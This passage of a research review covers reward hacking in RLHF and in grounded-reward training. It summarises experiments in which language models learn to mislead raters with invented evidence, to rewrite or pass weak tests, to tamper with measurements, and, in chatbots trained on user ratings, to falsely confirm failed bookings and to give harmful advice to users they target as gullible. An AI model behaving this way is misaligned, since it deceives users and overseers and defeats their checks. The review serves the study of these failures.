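# Misleading human raters and tampering with measurements: whether environmental rewards remove the problem or move it

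## Human ratings and environmental rewards, and how each can be fooled

Reward hacking is when an AI system earns high reward in training without doing what its designers wanted. Designers can seldom directly reward what they care about, so they reward a stand-in, such as a person's rating of an answer or the result of a software test. Training then favours whatever raises the stand-in. A model rated by people can earn more reward by misleading them, and a model that acts in the world and is rewarded based on sensors or records can earn more by tampering with them. Some researchers have proposed replacing human ratings with rewards based on the measured consequences of a model's actions. Whether that would remove the problem or only move it depends on how each source of reward fails.

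The training method behind all of this is reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random, but after many rounds it learns, without being shown how, to heat the room when it is cold. The agent learns about the goal only from the reward, so if the reward is wrong, the agent learns the wrong thing.

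### Reward from human judgments

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, but it is not clear which function. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this problem by learning the reward from people's judgments. The 2017 version, which used simulated robots and Atari games, already has all the parts of the method.

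The agent first acts, more or less at random, and the system records its behaviour. A person then watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, declares a tie or says that the two are impossible to compare. Next, the developers fit a reward model, a neural network that predicts these choices. The reward model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip. If the totals for clips A and B are R(A) and R(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

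exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

For example, if A totals 2 and B totals 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Fitting adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices people made. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximise the reward model's output, and clips of the new behaviour are sent back to the human raters.

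Collecting human comparisons throughout training matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start and then stopped updating the reward model, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. With new comparisons during training, the method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 judgments, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's blog post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip.

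Language models are trained in much the same way. In the standard recipe Lambert describes, developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers to the same prompt, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. The whole answer counts as one action and usually gets one score. Developers also subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is only a proxy and becomes unreliable under too much optimisation.

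The evaluator is the person or model whose judgment shapes the reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that when developers replace a human rater with an AI judge, the reward takes on that judge's blind spots and linguistic biases.

### Reward from measured consequences

An environmental reward, or grounded reward, is one that developers compute from the measured consequences of an agent's actions rather than from a person's judgment of those actions. The term "grounded reward" comes from *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, in which Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents should learn mainly from such signals.

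Unit tests are the most familiar case. A unit test runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the output with the expected one, and a developer can give a reward of 1 for code that passes every test and 0 otherwise. Lambert treats training on such checkable results, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as a standard stage in building current language models, alongside RLHF. An agent that schedules factory machines might instead earn reward for each kilowatt-hour by which metered electricity use falls below last month's, provided output stays the same. One that runs a small business might earn reward according to the company's bank balance at the end of the quarter.

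Environmental rewards differ from RLHF partly in their timing. A rater judges a business plan before anyone has tried it, while the bank balance comes in afterwards. For this reason, Silver and Sutton also count some human reports as grounded. If a user eats a cake and says whether it was tasty, the report measures a consequence of the recipe, whereas an expert who approves the recipe after reading it is only predicting the result.

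### Outcome, measurement and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that a model's "good score" could mean. The first is true correctness, written R*, which careful experts without a time limit can usually establish, but which is too expensive to establish for training. The second is the human rating, given by an ordinary person who has limited time and may overlook a subtle error or give credit for a confident tone. The third is the training reward, the number that the algorithm maximises, which is typically the output of a reward model that approximates human ratings.

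A model can earn a high training reward for output that humans would rate poorly. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model that was trained on an automatic score and produced barely readable summaries. That failure is fairly harmless, since anyone who looks at such a summary will reject it. It is worse when humans give incorrect output a high rating, because they then accept it. This second failure is also harder for a model to produce, because the model trains on the reward model's scores and never on the judgments of the people who evaluate it later. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF produces it.

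The same separation applies when the reward comes from an instrument. The outcome is what the designers want, in this case for the factory to use less electricity. The measurement is the reading on the meter, and the reward is the number a program computes from that reading. In the thermostat example, a real device would get its reward from a thermometer, so it would receive the full reward whenever the thermometer was warm, even if the room was cold.

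Measurement tampering means interfering with measurements so that they indicate success when the outcome was not achieved. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives each case several measurements and a ground-truth label for whether the outcome occurred. In one of its invented scenarios, an AI has a profit target, and an auditor verifies the result by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and going through the transactions. If every check indicates success, the case is a real positive when the money is there and a fake positive when it is missing.

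Overseers can rule out tampering on a trusted set of data, for example because they understand every step the agent took, but not on an untrusted set. Researchers look for tampering or deception with a probe or a chain-of-thought monitor. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect some property. A chain-of-thought monitor is a second model that checks the first one's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers often grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect detector. Roger and colleagues use a version that compares only real positives with fake ones.

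### Blind spots and interference

Most failures in this field can be sorted by whether the judge is a person or an instrument, and whether the agent only benefited from an existing weakness or acted on the judge. A blind spot is a kind of error that an evaluator or a measurement does not register, so it goes unpunished even if the agent does not interfere. Measurement tampering is interference with an instrument. Evaluator manipulation is the equivalent for people, in which the agent gains reward by giving the evaluator false beliefs or by exploiting the evaluator's emotions or preferences.

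| Judge | Blind spot, left as it is | Active interference |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A rater has ten minutes to check a program and misses that it fails on very large inputs. | An answer supports a wrong conclusion with an invented quotation, and the rater believes it. |
| An instrument | The tests use only small, simple inputs, so a program that fails on large ones passes. | The agent rewrites the tests so that they pass whatever the program does. |

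To decide which column a case belongs in, it helps to ask what the judge would have concluded if the agent had left it alone. The original tests would have failed the broken program, so it passed only because the agent rewrote them, whereas tests with simple inputs would have passed it anyway. The factory and bank account cases divide in the same way. If the meter covers the main hall but not the annexe, moving machines to the annexe exploits a blind spot, while wiring a machine around the meter is tampering. A loan also exploits a blind spot, because it raises the bank balance without any profit. Forging a bank website, as the AI does in one of Roger and colleagues' stories, is tampering. That AI also plans a deceptive email to the auditor, so it targets a person and an instrument at once.

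None of this requires intent. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more frequent if it scored well, so inventing quotations can become more common during training whether or not the model represents the rater as someone to deceive.

The grid has precedents. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) distinguished reward gaming, where an agent exploits a badly specified reward, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. They separated the two because a more accurate reward model can in principle cure gaming, while tampering may require better protection of the software, the hardware and the human feedback. Designers tend to overlook tampering because they commonly assume that an agent's actions cannot affect the specification of its task, as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observe in *Specification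 gaming*. That assumption holds in a sealed simulator, but in the real world the reward function is stored on a computer and the preferences are in a person's head, and an agent may be able to influence either.

Wang and colleagues sort by what the model exploits. They put blind spots and manipulation of the judge in one class and the rewriting of tests in another, which keeps the rows of the grid but merges two of its cells. Their survey helps to place AI judges, which belong in the top row with people because an AI judge forms an opinion of an output, can miss things, and can be swayed by text that a model addresses to it, such as a hidden instruction to approve. The user who reports on the cake also belongs there because, although the reward is grounded, an agent that wanted to corrupt it would have to influence a person.

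### The simulated robot hand

Real cases do not always fit one category. In a well-known example from the 2017 work on human preferences, an agent controlled a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects, and people judged its behaviour on video. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it "only appeared to be grasping it". OpenAI described this as a policy that tricks the evaluators. The original account is in the blog post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, although Krakovna and colleagues credited the research paper when they retold it in 2020.

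The researchers wanted the hand to grip the ball, but the raters saw only the picture from one camera. A flat picture contains little information about depth, so a hand around a ball and a hand some distance in front of it can look nearly alike. A rater could reasonably conclude that the hand was holding the ball. The reward model learned to predict that favourable judgment, and the agent collected the reward.

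The rater formed a false belief from an accurate camera image. Nobody had altered the camera, but it could not show depth, and the hand's position made the image misleading. The same camera would have exposed a hand that hovered off to one side. The case therefore combines an instrument's blind spot with the misleading of a person. Wang and colleagues list "camera-angle hacks" next to test rewriting as exploits of the environment, a classification that is easier to defend for the camera's blind spot than for the rater's false belief.

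The fix supports the reading that the sensor was the weak point. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate, instead of retraining the raters or asking them to be more careful. It reported that the lines dealt with the problem, but gave no figures for how often the hand had hovered or how well the lines worked. The episode is therefore more useful as an illustration than as evidence of how common such behaviour is.

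*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) later modelled the general situation mathematically. In the model, the rater sees only an observation of what happened, forms a belief about which events could have produced it, and scores the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. Suppose that a real grasp is worth 1 and a hovering hand 0, that both produce the same picture, and that a rater who sees the picture is 80% confident of a grasp. The perceived value of both is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Training on these judgments gives the agent no reason to prefer grasping, and if hovering is easier to do reliably, it earns a higher average score. Lang and colleagues prove that when each event always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited data favours the policy with the highest perceived value, whatever its true value. The gap between perceived and true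 value would close if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from that, which Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic. Such a rater would discount the picture if the hand usually hovers.

Their own main example uses a computer log instead of a camera. An AI assistant installs software for a user, the installation fails, and the assistant redirects the error message so that it never appears on the screen. A user who takes the absence of errors as a good sign rates the session highly. The assistant goes further than the robot hand because it misleads the person by changing the record itself.

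## The 2024 experiment on misleading raters, and its disputed replication

Wen and colleagues used hired people as raters, rather than the mathematical model of a rater in Lang and colleagues' proof. Their experiment, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, is the best-known evidence that RLHF can make a language model better at misleading its judges even when its developers don't intend it. Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, by prompting them to deceive, training them on malicious examples or designing rewards that were easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues tested whether the behaviour also appears without such help, and named it "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended"). In December 2025 three other researchers reported serious faults in the training set-up. They reran only one part of the experiment with corrections, and the effect disappeared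 in that part.

### Questions, programs and paid raters

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Wen and colleagues cut the answer options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Panels of three to five people without a time limit had established the correct answers. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

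The question-answering model went through RLHF twice, with a different reward model each time. The "task-specific" reward model learned from human judgments of answers and arguments, which Khan and colleagues had collected for a 2024 study of debates between language models. The "general" one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they used a rule to imitate a rater. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 tests of their own and had avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the original model passed. The rule had a correlation of 0.59 with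 real raters' verdicts, slightly below the 0.63 between two human raters and above the 0.49 between true correctness and raters' verdicts.

Both language models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. Human raters judged the models' output from before and after RLHF on 250 items per task, without knowing which version had produced it. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the answers to questions, and kept 35 after a trial round. They hired 20 students to judge the programs and kept 10. They removed people who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model, so the remaining raters were probably harder to mislead than average.

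Raters judging answers to questions had three minutes and could consult the passage, although most people would need about 15 minutes to read all of it. Raters judging programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. All raters stated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Raters earned more money for correct judgments.

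### More approval without more accuracy

In all three set-ups, approval rose clearly while correctness barely moved.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
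| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false positive rate. It covers only items the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in item difficulty cannot explain the increase. Of every 100 wrong answers, raters approved 41 before training with the task-specific reward model and 65 after. The error rate also includes correct outputs that raters rejected. Choosing between two answers at random gives an error rate of 50%, so raters with an error rate of 58.5% did worse than chance.

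The raters also became more confident in their mistakes. On questions, they more often said they were certain that a wrong answer was right. On programs, they more often chose 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% on programs, so a few gullible raters do not account for the higher averages. The programming result is the weakest statistically, since it comes from ten people and has a p-value of 0.049, against 0.003 for each of the question set-ups. Lower effort does not explain the increase either. Raters used their full three minutes on questions for both the original and trained models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, 558 seconds against 540.

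Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded true correctness, which can be computed for both datasets. People judged 160 of the 250 items. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. The increase in misleading output therefore came mainly from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning alone.

### How wrong outputs won approval

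The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its inventions were more convincing afterward. In one case, the trained model gave a wrong answer about the funding of open-access journals and supported it with quoted estimates of how many billions open access would add to national economies. The rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The original model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments often contradicted themselves, for instance by defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, the arguments were consistent, and their mistakes about cause and effect were harder to spot.

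The trained model invented evidence, used subtle fallacies and quoted selectively, all of which are evaluator manipulation. Selective quotation leads the rater to a wrong conclusion about the passage, even though every quoted word may be genuine.

The trained model's wrong programs misled raters mostly because they could pass all the tests a rater wrote, usually three to five, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the rater accepted a program from the trained model that passed only 26.8% of the full APPS tests and rejected one from the original model that passed 58.3%. The rater's tests used simple inputs, which the trained model's program handled. The training reward was similarly limited, since it was computed from two fixed tests. Raters wrote their own tests, which the model had never encountered, so what it had learned from the fixed tests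 carried over to people.

Training also removed the mistakes that raters look for first. In one problem, the program must decide whether a cinema clerk can give every customer change. The original program looked up earlier customers in the queue without checking that there were any, and the rater noticed. The program written after training included this check and passed all five of its rater's tests, but it was still wrong. Its remaining errors were of a kind that raters seldom check for, which makes this another blind spot.

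Less readable code is harder to classify. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters who could not follow the logic had to rely on tests, which the programs passed. Such a program contains no false statement, but it removes one of the rater's two ways of checking, and a rater might have caught the same mistake in clearly written code. Judged by what the rater would have concluded if left alone, this is closer to interference than to a blind spot.

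### Missing stories in the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, explain that they set out to build on the experiment using AI feedback, not to refute it. They first reran the training on QuALITY with the general reward model and got the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. Wen and colleagues had not known that the starting model they released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

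This led the critics to examine the code, where they found two problems. First, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Llama 2, the language model in the experiment, could process only 4,096 tokens at once, so some cutting was unavoidable, but not nearly that much. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified about 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. If a model answered the remaining 13% perfectly and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be about 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5, or 57%. Training in this set-up could therefore hardly have improved correctness much, whatever the reward.

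Second, the reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but no part of the story, so it could not tell a genuine quotation from an invented one. An argument that sounded right earned a high score even when it was wrong, and a policy that mostly had to guess could still raise its reward by arguing well.

On this account, the experiment resembles the deliberate demonstrations that Wen and colleagues had said it differed from. The account also fits their control, which used a reward computed from the correct answers. That reward contains exactly the information that the reward model lacked, and with it the models misled people much less.

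The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Both might encourage dense, complicated code, either to fit the space or to cover cases that the missing text could have mentioned. But in the longer LessWrong version, the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming effect.

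### The corrected rerun

Chandna and colleagues then changed three things. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model of similar size that can process 128,000 tokens. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering and the reward model received instructions close to those in the debate study by Khan and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. The training reward also rose, so the model now earned it largely by answering correctly.

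Any of the three changes could have produced this result, so the critics ran an ablation, an experiment that undoes one change to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and the new prompts but restored the shortened stories and the reward model that was given no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that the model needed the full story to learn the task, but reward hacking did not return.

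Missing information was therefore not enough to produce the original pattern. The older model or the older prompts must have contributed too, and the critics did not test the two separately. They argue that the effect is fragile in either case, because it disappears with a newer model or with slightly more realistic prompts. That is reasonable, but it does not fit well with their summary, in which they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information.

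The new prompts may matter more than they appear to, because they describe a checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified against the story, and they instruct the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. If the checker worked as described, it would have removed much of the benefit of inventing quotations, even for a reward model that had no access to the story.

The critics also counted a run as reward hacking only if the training reward rose while accuracy fell, whereas Wen and colleagues had reported that human approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A model that guessed at chance and became steadily more persuasive would not meet the critics' definition, yet it would mislead people in the way the original paper described. Only human raters could have settled whether the model in the ablation did this.

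The rerun did not include any. It also covered only one of the three set-ups, since the critics did not retrain the programming model or the question-answering model with the task-specific reward model. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, which strained an academic budget. The critics call their experimental evidence partial, but they think the faults in the code are enough on their own to threaten the conclusions.

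### The reply, and what remains of the result

In a reply included in the LessWrong version, Wen and colleagues call the flaws in the reward models, including the missing information, an intrinsic part of the design rather than a mistake. A person with little time cannot check every answer against a long article, and a reward model without the article was meant to imitate that person. They add that common training software also truncates long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the models to deceive anyone. In their view, an exploitable reward does not make the exploitation intentional, because by that standard exploitation in almost all RLHF would count as intentional.

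The last point is sound, but the comparison with a hurried person is weaker. The human raters had the passage beside the argument and could look for a quotation in it, while the reward model could check nothing. In the debate study that Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent, judges without the full text had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations. The critics also object that the paper never mentions these limits, which is slightly too strong, because an appendix lists the reward model's inputs and the story is not among them. But the appendix also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so few readers would have noticed that the reward model lacked it. A commenter on the LessWrong post observed that later papers often cite the experiment as a natural example of misalignment.

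The critique does not contradict the finding that these models, trained in this way, persuaded these raters to approve more wrong answers, but it does undermine the claim that a standard RLHF pipeline would have the same effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that deployed systems trained on user feedback have misled people. They dispute how strongly the incentive operates when developers use paid annotators and give their models enough information. The increases of about 24 points on questions are therefore a poor estimate for ordinary RLHF. The 18-point increase on programs has held up better, though it depends on ten raters and a rule used in place of a reward model.

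### A rater who cannot know and a rater who is deceived

Part of the dispute comes from treating ignorance and deception as the same thing. Raters may lack the evidence to tell good output from bad whatever the model does, but they are deceived only if something the model did causes them to hold a false belief. Ignorance makes raters easier to deceive, but does not guarantee that they will be.

In Wen and colleagues' control on the question task, the model was rewarded for true correctness. It learned to pick better answers but was not rewarded for improving its arguments. Raters found the arguments unconvincing and tended to choose "unsure", aware that they still did not know the answer. When the model was trained with the reward models instead, raters with the same three minutes and the same kind of passage more often expressed certainty in a wrong answer.

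Lang and colleagues give this distinction a mathematical form. For any course of events, they define the overestimation error as

max(0, perceived value − true value).

They then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best. The policy shows "deceptive inflation" if it has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher perceived value than the reference. If a rater overrates both policies by the same amount, the policy has not inflated anything. The rise in false positives from 41.0% to 65.1% is a rough experimental counterpart, with the original model as the reference. Raters already made the errors behind the 41.0% with the original model, so only the increase of about 24 points came with the training.

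A policy can also show "overjustification", which means that it leads the rater to underestimate its work less, but lowers the true value in doing so. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs a software package correctly but prints a long log that the user does not want, because a sceptical user would assume from silence that nothing had happened. They prove that if each event always produces the same observation, and RLHF and the true objective favour different policies, the policy that RLHF favours must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

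The remedies also differ. Becoming more suspicious may help a rater who is being deceived, but it does not help one who lacks evidence. In the robot-hand example, the choices of a rater who is 80% confident of a grasp reveal only the weighted average 0.8 × (value of a grasp) + 0.2 × (value of hovering). The earlier values of 1 and 0 give an average of 0.8, but so do 0.75 for a grasp and 1 for hovering. Even with an exact model of the rater's beliefs, a system could not determine from these choices which behaviour the rater wanted. Lang and colleagues call the range of values that fit the same choices the ambiguity, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. The reward model without a story similarly lacked evidence, which is why giving it the story made so much difference.

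In the QuALITY experiment, the policy usually didn't know the answer either, so it had little opportunity to tell the truth. By contrast, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a shopping chatbot that had a complete table of product features and prices, which the customer could not see. The customer rated the conversation before finding out whether the purchase was any good. Liang and colleagues scored the real outcome as −1 if the product lacked a required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

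Training on these immediate ratings raised satisfaction steadily, while the real outcome fell below zero, so the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, although its own table showed that neither did. When raters learned how the purchase had turned out before they gave their ratings, training improved the outcome as well as the ratings. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the raters in training. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with people, who got better outcomes from the chatbot whose raters had known the results and were more satisfied with it.

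*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a shopping test, where RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. It also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with literally true statements. These experiments are evidence for the incentive that Wen and colleagues proposed, but in settings where the rater could not check the facts at the time of rating.

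### Later experiments with AI judges and weak tests

The 2026 experiments closest to the 2024 one replaced the human raters with AI judges. This makes long training runs affordable and tests whether reward hacking occurs only when the judge lacks information. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The judge received the whole question and the whole visible solution. When it tried the problems itself, it solved about two-thirds of them.

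Accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6%, then fell with further training, while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts on correctness became less reliable. Reward hacking can thus occur in a pipeline without truncated inputs if the judge is weaker than the model it judges. The early improvement also matters for interpreting the corrected QuALITY rerun, because a rise in accuracy over one training run does not rule out a later fall.

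Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a critic, which earned reward for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. The critic needed a length cap. Without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that AI judges of school-level mathematics problems were easy to exploit through reinforcement learning when they had no examples to guide them. The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so they count as blind spots rather than elaborate deception. Neither study had human raters, so neither shows how often people would have accepted the same mistakes.

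The programming result also has a partial counterpart. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on short Python problems, using either the original tests, about three per problem, or a replacement set of about 105 per problem, with everything else identical. In the main experiment, 2,821 programs rewarded by the original tests failed the larger set. Zhang judged 48% of them to be actually wrong and attributed the other failures to quirks of the tests. But the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. On new problems, the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than the others.

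This suggests a more modest explanation for the programs that passed raters' tests. Wen and colleagues proposed that the model may have learned to predict which tests people would write. A model that only became better at handling small, simple inputs would also pass those tests, without representing the person writing them. The two experiments differ too much to settle which explanation is right. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, were trained for 400 steps on easier problems, and were never evaluated by human raters. Zhang also did not measure readability, and better handling of simple inputs would not explain why the programs in the 2024 experiment became harder to read.

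## Chatbots trained on approval from their own users

Wen and colleagues paid their raters to judge correctness and knew the right answers themselves. A company that runs a chatbot can also collect judgments from its users through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. This feedback is free, arrives continuously and comes from the person the reply was meant for. Companies also have a commercial reason to train on it, since satisfied users come back.

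Users judge answers differently from paid annotators. An annotator usually rates an answer to somebody else's question, whereas a user may want to hear that a bad plan is a good one. Users often rate an answer before its consequences appear, and they see the chat window but not the tools the model uses. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. But a chatbot has the user's messages and sometimes a stored profile, which it can use to adapt to that person's weaknesses.

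### Training on simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when developers train on such ratings. Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models, usually a second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the simulated user assigned to each. For example, a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 9 would give a reward of 8.3.

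Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one reply at a time, so developers cannot directly use the standard RLHF method, which relies on comparisons between replies. Williams and colleagues instead used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only examples marked as good or bad. In each round, the current model held a batch of conversations with the simulated users, who scored them. The top sixteenth became thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down examples. KTO then made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, and the updated model held the next batch. The rounds continued until the reward stopped rising.

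The conversations covered four kinds of use, with about 128,000 different openings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do | Mean rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit | 4.3 → 8.6 |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool fails | Hide the failure | 2.9 → 8.3 |
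| Action advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful | Play down the harm | 8.4 → 9.5 |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking about a political topic | Agree, however extreme the opinion | 6.8 → 9.6 |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost always behaved acceptably outside the action-advice setting. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

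In the action-advice setting, the user acts on the advice and then returns. In one conversation, a transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip a day's immunosuppressant, and the trained model suggests taking a break. The patient skips the dose, feels wonderful and tells the chatbot so. Like the verdict on the cake in Silver and Sutton's example, this feedback reports a consequence the user has experienced, but it comes too early to show whether the body will reject the organ, which is the consequence that matters. Harmful choices always felt good at first in the simulation, but they would not always do so in real life.

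### A restaurant booking that never happened

In one booking conversation, a user wants to celebrate an anniversary at a rooftop restaurant. The model asks for details, and the user gives the restaurant's name, a date, a time and the number of guests. The model passes these to a reservation tool, which returns an error: the system is down, and the assistant should not provide false information. The user doesn't see the model's request to the tool or the error.

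If the model admits that the booking failed, the user tends to give a low rating. But sometimes the model says that the table is booked, and the user, who cannot tell that this is false, gives a high rating. Conversations like this end up in the top sixteenth, and KTO makes their replies more likely. By the end of training, the model congratulates the couple and confirms a table for two at 7:30 p.m. In other conversations, it ignores the error and keeps asking for details, or questions whether the user should go at all.

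Carroll (2024), in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, said that every user is exploitable in this setting because nobody can check the tool call at the time. The hidden call is a blind spot, but the false confirmation is evaluator manipulation, because without it the user would not have believed the booking was made. The tool failed every time, so the model could never get a high rating by making a real booking, yet the mean rating rose from 2.9 to 8.3. A real service would succeed most of the time, so lying would be rewarded less often, but the model would have the same incentive to lie whenever a booking failed.

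### Targeting 2% of users

Because users differ in how they respond to bad advice in therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues created two groups of users. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot approved of their harmful plans, while the others preferred replies that were kind but set limits. Each user had a stored profile with character traits that hinted at which group they belonged to. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful advice while treating everyone else appropriately.

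Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. The profiles differ only in character traits. The trained model praises the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offers to look for its causes. It tells the gullible Mateo that his staff and family are "weak and incompetent" and that he should shout more.

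The average ratings explain why the model learned to tell the groups apart. A model trained only on gameable users received 8.61 from them but 1.42 from the others. If 2% of users were gameable, its average would be 0.02 × 8.61 + 0.98 × 1.42 = 1.56, far below the original model's 6.74. The model trained on the mixed population received 6.50 from gameable users and 7.14 from the others, an average of 7.13. Gameable users had given the original model 4.30, so their higher ratings added only 0.02 × 2.20, or about 0.04 points, to the average, and a developer who monitored only the average would be unlikely to notice the change. The mixed-population model's 6.50 from gameable users was also well below the 8.61 they gave the model trained only on them, so it did not exploit this small group as fully as it could have.

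The model could learn to identify gameable users from profiles that didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, it learned even faster when the only clue was whether the user liked red or blue. It also learned without profiles, although less accurately. When the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, the model gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others, who would never have rewarded such replies.

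### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix in public data about helpful and harmless answers throughout training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the public data made up 75% of the training data.

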